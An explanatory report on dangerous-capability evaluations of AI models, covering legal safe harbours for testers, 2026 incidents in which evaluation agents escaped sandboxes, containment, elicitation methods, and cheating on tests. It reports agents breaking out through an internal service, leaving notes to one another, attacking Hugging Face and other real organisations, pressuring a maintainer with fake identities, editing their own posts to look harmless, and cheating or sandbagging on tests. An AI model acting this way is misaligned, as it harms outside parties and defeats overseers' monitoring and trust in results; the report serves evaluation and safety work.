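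In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Because the policy is only guidance, the department can withdraw it without asking Congress. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. A jailbreak of an AI model may count as a security flaw, but the model's ability to answer virology questions is not obviously one, so a researcher who measures that ability can't be sure the policy protects her.

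British testers have less protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer, even without damaging anything, and it contains no defence for security research in the public interest. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at adding a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Until Parliament changes the act, a British tester depends on the computer owner's consent for legal protection.

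In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts, and an independent body such as a university could help decide who qualifies. The technical promise may matter more from day to day, because systems that automatically ban abusers can easily ban red-teamers by mistake. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, added proposals for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared centre to pass each report to every developer it affects.

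These proposals still depend on developers' agreement. OpenAI widened its legal protection to include some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the first paper. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by having developers who sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. But signing is voluntary, and a developer's promise covers only its own systems, so it doesn't give researchers the right to let the model act on anyone else's.

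The law is also unclear about evaluators whose agents attack a stranger by accident. The main American and British offences require a person to have intended the access or known that it was unauthorised, and an evaluator who thought the test environment was sealed may have done neither. The stranger might still be able to sue for negligence. The court would probably consider what the evaluators had done to contain the agent and what warnings they had received.

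### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had authorised its agents to attack practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another, but they could install software through an internal service that had an outside connection.

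OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, from 8 July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online and used the service to leave messages for one another. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their tasks, and they broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used a stranger's account on another service to store material for the attack.

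OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving one another notes since 12 May, and some agents had reached the internet by 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service, and OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents found a new way out the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

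Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected its data. OpenAI began the investigation that connected its agents to the attack only after a separate alert on 19 July about activity inside its own network. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which it improved using knowledge of the incident, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the agents' behaviour with METR, says that checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its work. It also believes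 that the redactions to its own account removed some important information.

### A connection that nobody knew was open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had authorised exercises in which a model attacks a machine on a private network to find a hidden piece of text, using environments supplied by Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

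In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further in. In the third exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

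Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives complained that the earliest of the three, from April, went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic (2026) later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and which it found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

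Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had been given false information and repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The later assessment concludes that the models also reasoned in a biased way and were reckless. Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and edited what it saw, so that the real internet looked less and less like a simulation. The model became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it generally kept attacking until the evidence that the target was real was unambiguous. These reruns are better evidence than the model's own statements, because they test whether its supposed belief affected its actions. The false prompt still mattered, and Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments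 had been sealed.

### Internet access by design

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it wanted to reproduce the conditions a capable human attacker would work under and let the agents download tools. It also arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers to be switched off. In late July it ran a challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

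In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. It also sent harmful files to real people. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but AISI says that several cases only narrowly avoided harm and that this depended on people being alert.

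The activity started on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, the team had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and the two worked together to notify the users the agents had contacted. The team caught the traffic through general network monitoring, as AISI had no monitoring specific to the evaluation. The law firm Pinsent Masons, summarising AISI's technical report, notes that the agents had not been told explicitly what they were not allowed to do online.

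Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs. These rates are less precise than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In August AISI said that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. On 23 October AISI published a further analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and treats the case as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not act as its developers intended. Both explanations can be right. Tighter network controls could have prevented the attack regardless of the model's tendencies, but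 GPT-5.6 Sol also had internet access and almost always stayed within the intended scope.

### Barriers, monitors and a way to stop

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's technical report calls for several controls that don't depend on one another. If two barriers each fail once in 100 runs and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together about once in 10,000 runs. If both rely on the same internal service, a single flaw in that service can defeat both, and they may fail together in close to one in 100 runs. Even that rate is optimistic for an agent that searches for flaws, because once it finds one, it can use it in every run until somebody repairs it.

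Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. Before every evaluation, testers should verify that the sandbox's only outside connection is to the model itself. They should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. AISI has published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape a sandbox.

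A trial escape is a capability test, so a failure to escape is another null result. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of getting out in any run. In 20 trial runs, the evaluators would have a 98% chance of seeing no escape. In the 10,000 runs that follow, at least one escape is almost certain. Anthropic therefore recommends long trials, but evaluators also need to plan for an escape that the trials didn't reveal.

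Task difficulty also affects containment. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. An agent that keeps trying and failing by the permitted route is more likely to look for another one. Evaluators should therefore check that each task has a solution. They need to do this anyway, because failing an impossible task shows nothing about a model's ability. The agent also needs a way to give up. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

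During the run, a monitor should have a copy of the scope and be able to end the exercise. Anthropic's new monitor blocks an action if the model seems to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly gained internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the old transcripts, and the live ones caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Evaluators should therefore have a fixed rule that ends the run when any data is sent to a public address, even if they also use a cleverer monitor, because the model's reasoning can't change how a fixed rule is applied.

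Someone also has to act on the alert. In June, OpenAI's responders looked at a real warning and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects the people who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule will sometimes interrupt a harmless test, wasting computing time and perhaps causing a missed deadline, but those losses fall on the developer rather than on people outside the company.

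Evaluators need to keep full logs, because they may discover only later what they should have been looking for. Anthropic could reconstruct its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. The logs should be stored where the agent can't alter them. In AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code.

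The plan should also specify who will notify the owners of any system an agent reaches, and how quickly. Two of Anthropic's victims didn't know that anyone had broken in, so they couldn't have changed their stolen credentials until Anthropic told them.

### What a sealed test leaves out

Most of these precautions make the test less like a real attack. An agent in a sealed sandbox cannot search the web, download new tools or telephone the hospital's receptionist, as a criminal could. If the agent fails, it may be only because it lacked a tool that any attacker could get. When AISI released its own sandboxing software in 2025, it complained that existing sandboxes could prevent an agent from reaching the internet and so were unsuitable for testing the full range of things an agent might do.

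After the July incident, AISI decided that evaluators must justify internet access in each case instead of granting it by default. It also planned finer controls over which parts of a network an agent can reach, monitors that can block actions as they happen, and extra checks that its tasks are solvable. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work remaining. AISI says it wants to keep the realism its evaluations need, but they will probably become somewhat less realistic. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and any meaningful restriction will sometimes stop an agent from doing something a real attacker could do.

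How much a test loses by cutting off the internet depends on the claim it is meant to support. To find out whether a model can write an exploit for a known flaw, evaluators can put the necessary tools and a saved copy of the relevant web pages inside the sandbox. This test loses little, though an agent with the whole internet might have found something the evaluators didn't think to include. A sealed test is much weaker evidence about whether an agent could carry out a whole attack on its own, because a real attack may depend on deceiving people or using a stranger's computer. If a model fails such a test, the evaluators can claim only that it couldn't succeed without outside connections.

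Evaluators can recover some of what is missing by simulating the outside world. On 28 September AISI reported a fully simulated test of whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack without being asked to. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target will later install. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had discovered this kind of behaviour in July only because an agent tried it on real people, but by September it could compare models on it without exposing anyone.

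A simulation can still give the wrong rate of harmful actions if models behave differently when they think the environment is simulated. Anthropic built a simulated version of Mythos 5's exercise, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems. The attacks show that a model can carry out the simulated steps, which is what a capability test needs, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would do so in a real system.

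Small details of a simulation can involve the same trade-off. Evaluators could have avoided the mix-up over the company's name by using a web address ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that it can never belong to a real site. But ".test" would also give the model a strong hint that it is in an evaluation. Evaluators would do better to register a realistic address and use that, so that an agent that gets out of the simulation reaches their own server.

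Clear limits in the prompt probably reduce realism less than sealing the network does, because a model that obeys them can still use all its skill on the permitted target. A criminal wouldn't set such limits, so evaluators should check, in a fully sealed environment, whether adding them lowers the score. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. But evaluators can't rely on instructions for containment, because a hundredfold reduction still leaves some attacks when they run a test many thousands of times.

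The hardest tests can't meet all of these conditions. For instance, a rule against tasks with no known solution would have stopped AISI from running Zero Energy and learning that two models could take over the network. Evaluators who want to keep such tests should isolate them more tightly and monitor them more closely than other tests, because a persistent agent is most likely to look outside the test environment when its task has no known solution.

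## Drawing out the model's best performance

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested could complete The Last Ones, its simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no takeovers and might have concluded that even Claude Mythos Preview couldn't take over a small, undefended network. A model may fail because it lacks the capability or because the test was too weak to draw it out, so its failures mean little until evaluators have made a serious effort to help it succeed.

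*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when evaluators ask. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well, even if no one has found that prompt. The prompt mustn't supply the ability itself. For example, someone testing whether a model can translate French may tell it to act as a professional translator, but may not paste in a dictionary. To rule out a capability, evaluators have to show that the model doesn't possess it, but they can only observe what it exhibits.

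### Removing the refusals

A refusal counts as a failure on a capability test, so evaluators should start with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, often called a "helpful-only" version. This can make more difference than anything else, as it did when SecureBio's score for GPT-6.2 Astra rose from zero to 69.8%. Removing refusals can leave the model's knowledge intact. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3 models to comply with requests. The models refused much less and still did as well on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry.

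Evaluators need to check how often the helpful-only version still refuses. Bowen and colleagues criticize Anthropic for testing a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models without reporting how often it refused. They also complain that some Meta models still refused in tests that Meta described as "without guardrails".

The developer has to make this version and guard it against theft. Attackers who can download a model can easily make their own version of it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, attackers have to steal it or rely on jailbreaks, which may work only some of the time.

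### Better prompts and agent software

Small changes in wording can affect how well a model performs. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes prompts that encourage a model to plan or divide a task into parts, tools such as a command line, and setups in which several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Its checklist also includes first running a pilot study and fixing glaring failures. For instance, an agent that keeps typing commands in the wrong format may fail every task for a reason unrelated to its hacking ability.

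METR (2024) measured how much this kind of work adds. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server or building a simple website. With basic agent software, the raw model succeeded on about 5% of tasks, and the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions succeeded on about 30%. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing and editing files. It also had the agent propose eight actions at every step and take the one that a second model rated highest. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

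METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. But the choice of agent program could easily make a model look less capable. With the same underlying model, two well-known open-source programs did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

Prompts and agent software mostly take staff time to develop, and attackers can copy them more easily than anything else on the evaluators' list. Once someone publishes a good prompt or agent program, an amateur can use it without understanding why it works.

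### More attempts, and longer ones

Evaluators can also let the model try again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper by researchers at AISI and two universities, let six models submit up to 999 answers to each problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated tries raised scores by about 9 percentage points when the model wasn't told whether its answers were right and by about 25 when it was.

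Someone breaking into a network can see whether an exploit worked, but a person following a model's instructions for making a chemical has to carry them out to learn whether they are correct, which costs money and may poison him. A test that counts the model as successful if any one of many answers is correct therefore overstates how much the model would help him. Repeated attempts are also risky for the network intruder, since each failed attack on a live system may alert its defenders.

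The other way to use more computing is to allow longer attempts. METR's agents in 2024 had 500,000 tokens per task, and their scores had levelled off by that point. Newer models keep improving far beyond it. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI ran models on private hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular ran similar tests with up to 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

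Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI says that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens could have reported little capability in a model that would succeed 30% of the time with the larger budget.

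A fixed token budget also cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI estimates that agents need thousands of tokens for work that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. It measured the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to around four hours with 50 million. For the most advanced models, it rose from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation, because AISI had earlier said the longest task in its cyber suite takes 12 hours.

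Larger budgets don't help everywhere. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only about 0.3 points. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more cyberattack challenges as spending rose, but their scores on a benchmark of investigating intrusions didn't meaningfully improve. AISI thinks more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. If so, small budgets are a bigger flaw in tests of hacking than in tests that ask for written advice on biology.

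At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. AISI's later study made five attempts at each of 71 tasks, which would cost about $3,550 per model at that average price. Ordinary criminals could afford that, so an evaluator who uses a smaller budget to save money may be simulating a weaker attacker than the one she is worried about.

### Training on the task

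Evaluators can also train the model on the dangerous task. To test how well this draws out an existing ability, researchers need positive controls, which are models known to have an ability they don't show. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models to do well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Most of the capable models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the weaker one usually had 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

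Training on a few good demonstrations often recovered most of the model's hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one demonstration was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations in one subject usually restored performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

When the demonstrations came from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models recovered only part of their ability, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

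When the researchers had no good demonstrations, they tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It worked much less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very weak at the subject, and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward. This is a serious problem for dangerous-capability evaluations. If a model almost never succeeds at designing a new kind of attack, evaluators have little to reward and may have no expert demonstrations to use instead.

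These hidden abilities were probably easier to recover than real ones would be. In a small experiment by the same group, unlocking an ability took two to four times as much data when models had learned to hide it from the start of training rather than afterwards. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting still worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only further training did. They recommend further training whenever evaluators have the access to do it, and their results suggest that combining methods works better than using one alone.

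*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that if a test model reveals its hidden ability at the first attempt, this shows only that the ability was poorly hidden, and the same method might fail on a more capable model. The paper therefore describes test models trained to resist both prompting and further training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly cautions that it may be easier to restore the full performance of a password-locked model than of one that underperforms for reasons of its own. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that training a model to copy human experts could miss its real ability if the model would do the task best with a strategy no human would use.

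Training requires expert demonstrations or a reliable way to score answers, and for biological weapons both are hazardous to create. Anyone can train a model they have downloaded or stolen. Some companies also let customers train a model through a paid service, and Bowen and colleagues cite research in which people easily bypassed the checks on these services.

Training can also teach a model something it couldn't do before. Greenblatt and colleagues knew that the ability was already there, but evaluators of an ordinary model often can't tell whether training uncovered an ability or created it. The difference matters little if the threat model includes someone who steals the model, because the thief could train it too.

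### What outside testers can use

Outside testers can use these methods only as far as the developer lets them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the output, though the developer may also supply a helpful-only version, switch off the classifiers and show the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, testers can also see some of the model's internal workings and train it on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and change everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

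Each restriction on testers' access makes it easier to miss a capability. If testers can't read the model's reasoning, they may mistake an unstated refusal for a lack of ability. If the developer limits how many prompts they can send, they may never see a rare success. Testers with grey-box access may be able to look up the probability the model assigns to a short answer instead of waiting for it to appear.

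Testers often run out of time as well, and they gain little from deeper access if they have no time to learn how to use it. Under the European code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but UK AISI and another outside evaluator had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, from first access to final report, took 15 weekdays. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new evaluations, build agent software for the task or rerun tests that went wrong.

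Developers have some good reasons for restricting access. An outsider who can train the model or study its classifiers learns things that would help an attacker, and competitors would like to know how the model works. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or inviting testers to work on site. They suggest white-box access when a deployment decision depends on the results. By that standard, a developer that cites an outside test to justify releasing a model without extra safeguards should have given the testers its deepest level of access, but few outside testers get anything close to that.

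### Reporting both sets of results

Bowen and colleagues want developers to publish results from before and after they add safeguards, because two models with the same score can require opposite decisions. A capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may be safe to offer through the developer's own servers, but publishing its weights would be reckless. If a model agrees to dangerous requests but can't help much, it may be safe to release, though the developer will need better safeguards for its successor.

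Bowen and colleagues argue that people can plan better for later models if they know both whether the current model can do a dangerous task and whether it refuses. They are replying to the objection that a safety case needs only one sound argument, so refusals don't matter once the developer has shown that the model can't do the task. A more immediate reason to publish both results is that either argument may be wrong. The evaluators may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or someone may find a new jailbreak. A reader who has only one set of results can't tell how bad things would be if those results were misleading.

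A case study by Bowen and colleagues shows how hard it is to use such results well. They had no helpful-only versions of four leading models from 2024, so they estimated capability with about 400 chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. Both models also refused most of a separate set of 39 dangerous questions. Because both scores were below an illustrative limit of 60%, Bowen and colleagues suggest that these two models may be safe even if anyone could download them.

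Bowen and colleagues say these are not definitive safety assessments, but the suggestion still treats a minimum as if it were a maximum. Nobody had given the models tools or trained them on the subject, and an improvement of just over five points would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet above the limit. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend reading evaluation results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin.

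### When to stop

Evaluators can always try one more prompt, so they need a rule for when to stop. A common one is to stop when extra effort no longer raises the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* makes this precise by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Here g is the improvement, in percentage points, that a tenfold increase in budget would bring at the current rate. In the study, a value below 1 counts as a plateau. If the last doubling raised a score from 40% to 40.2%, g is about 0.7 and the score has plateaued. If it raised the score to 41%, g is about 3.3 and the model is still improving. On AISI's 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

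A plateau can also mislead, because it applies only to the method the evaluators varied. HealthBench scores barely moved when the models got more tokens. But when the researchers divided the same budget among ten attempts and counted the best one, the share of conversations that reached a set standard rose from 50% to 78%. Part of that increase comes from picking the best of ten answers, but an evaluator who saw only the flat curve would have missed the increase entirely.

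A plateau is more convincing when several teams reach it independently with different methods. If they all use the same open-source agent program and published prompts, they may agree only because they missed the same ways to improve the model's performance. Developers could reduce this problem by having one team focus on training the model and another on agent software, with each trying to beat the other's score.

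Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It normally falls as the budget rises, then climbs again as runs with no hope of succeeding continue. The lowest point is a sensible place to stop when estimating what a cost-conscious attacker would do, but an intelligence service trying to get into one particular network would keep spending well past it. AISI is working on a different rule, a "minimum informative budget", which would be based on whether more computing still lets the model solve harder tasks.

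Even a good stopping rule can't account for improvements that people make after the test, so METR recommends adding a safety margin. Its 2024 results suggest that the margin needed depends on who makes the improvements. Ten percentage points would have covered METR's own work on prompts and tools, but not the gain of roughly 25 points from OpenAI's training. AISI says research has found that elicitation can improve performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. The margin should be largest when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, since the developer can't withdraw the model if somebody later finds a better elicitation method.

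### Elicitation that no attacker could match

Testers can also go too far in drawing out a model's capabilities. A specialist team with a helpful-only model, expert demonstrations, an answer key and unlimited computing power may be testing a system that no criminal will ever have. If that system succeeds, the developer may restrict a useful product because of a danger that exists only in its own laboratory. METR (2024) published an example protocol intended to test for dangerous autonomy without being overly conservative. AISI tries to match its methods to the skills, knowledge and computing power that different attackers would have.

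The objection that red teams have unrealistic advantages is sound when the model succeeds but not when it fails. As Barnett and Thiergart pointed out, attackers can't get more from a model than better-equipped evaluators can, so the team's extra advantages strengthen a null result. A success with every advantage shows only that the model has the capability under those conditions. Evaluators can then remove the advantages one at a time to see when the model stops succeeding. If it needs training on classified research, the finding matters for governments but is little evidence of what amateurs could do.

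In the claim about amateurs who want a hospital's patient records, the $500 budget would pay for about 50 attempts at the average cost of AISI's 50-million-token runs, or for nearly three runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy. An evaluator who gave the model a single short attempt would therefore underestimate what even these amateurs could do. Training the model on expert break-ins would overestimate it, unless the model's weights were public and somebody else had already done the training and shared the result.

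What an attacker can afford also changes. AISI points out that as tokens become cheaper, so do capabilities that only a large budget could reveal. If prices fell by 90%, the amateurs' $500 would buy what $5,000 buys now. Evaluators who leave out a method because criminals can't afford it should therefore record the price they assumed and test again when it falls.

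## Checking how the model behaved during the test

Suppose an agent gets into the patient records of a simulated hospital in 12 of 40 attempts. The evaluators need to read the transcripts before they report a success rate of 30%. The agent may have succeeded in some attempts by finding the answer in the test software instead of breaking into the network, and it may have held back on purpose in some of the attempts that failed.

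Cheating raises the score if evaluators count cheated attempts as successes. If they count them as failures, the score may be too low, because the agent might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. A reviewer can often spot cheating in the commands the agent ran, such as a search for the file that holds the answer. Sandbagging lowers the score, and the reviewer may see only what look like ordinary mistakes.

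Evaluation awareness can bias a test result in either direction or have no effect. A model that recognises a capability test and does its best gets an accurate score, but recognising the test also lets a model underperform only when the result matters. In a propensity test, a model that suspects it is being watched may behave better than it would in real use, while one that thinks the whole situation is fake may be more reckless. A reviewer may or may not find signs of this awareness in the model's written reasoning.

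### Cheating on capability tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines how five leading models behaved on cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find hidden text. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was out of scope or against the rules and the model used it as a shortcut to the goal. All five tried to cheat without being prompted. AISI ran each model 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which would be about 67 runs.

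The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the test software to see if it would leak the answer. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its model. AISI used another AI model as a monitor to find the cheating, and checked the monitor against examples people had identified. Because the monitor may have missed some cases, the reported rates are minimums.

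Asking the models whether they had cheated didn't work well, because they admitted it inconsistently and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Reviewers therefore have to look mainly at what the model did. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. This is itself a null result, so its reliability depends on how often the reviewers notice cheating when it occurs.

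Cheating sometimes makes almost no difference to a score. Anthropic revised its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detector found more improper solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. One score fell from 83.97% to 83.73% and another from 86.81% to 86.57%. The detector had flagged 11 solutions behind the second score. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. Marking all 11 as failures would have understated what the model could do, so evaluators should close the loophole and repeat the task when they have time.

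### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made a much larger difference to a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning.

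METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

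METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Each rule for scoring the runs where the model cheated makes an assumption about what it would have done otherwise. The usual rule, which counts these runs as failures, assumes that the model would have failed all the tasks where it cheated, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining runs are representative, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

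METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, since only five of the 228 are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

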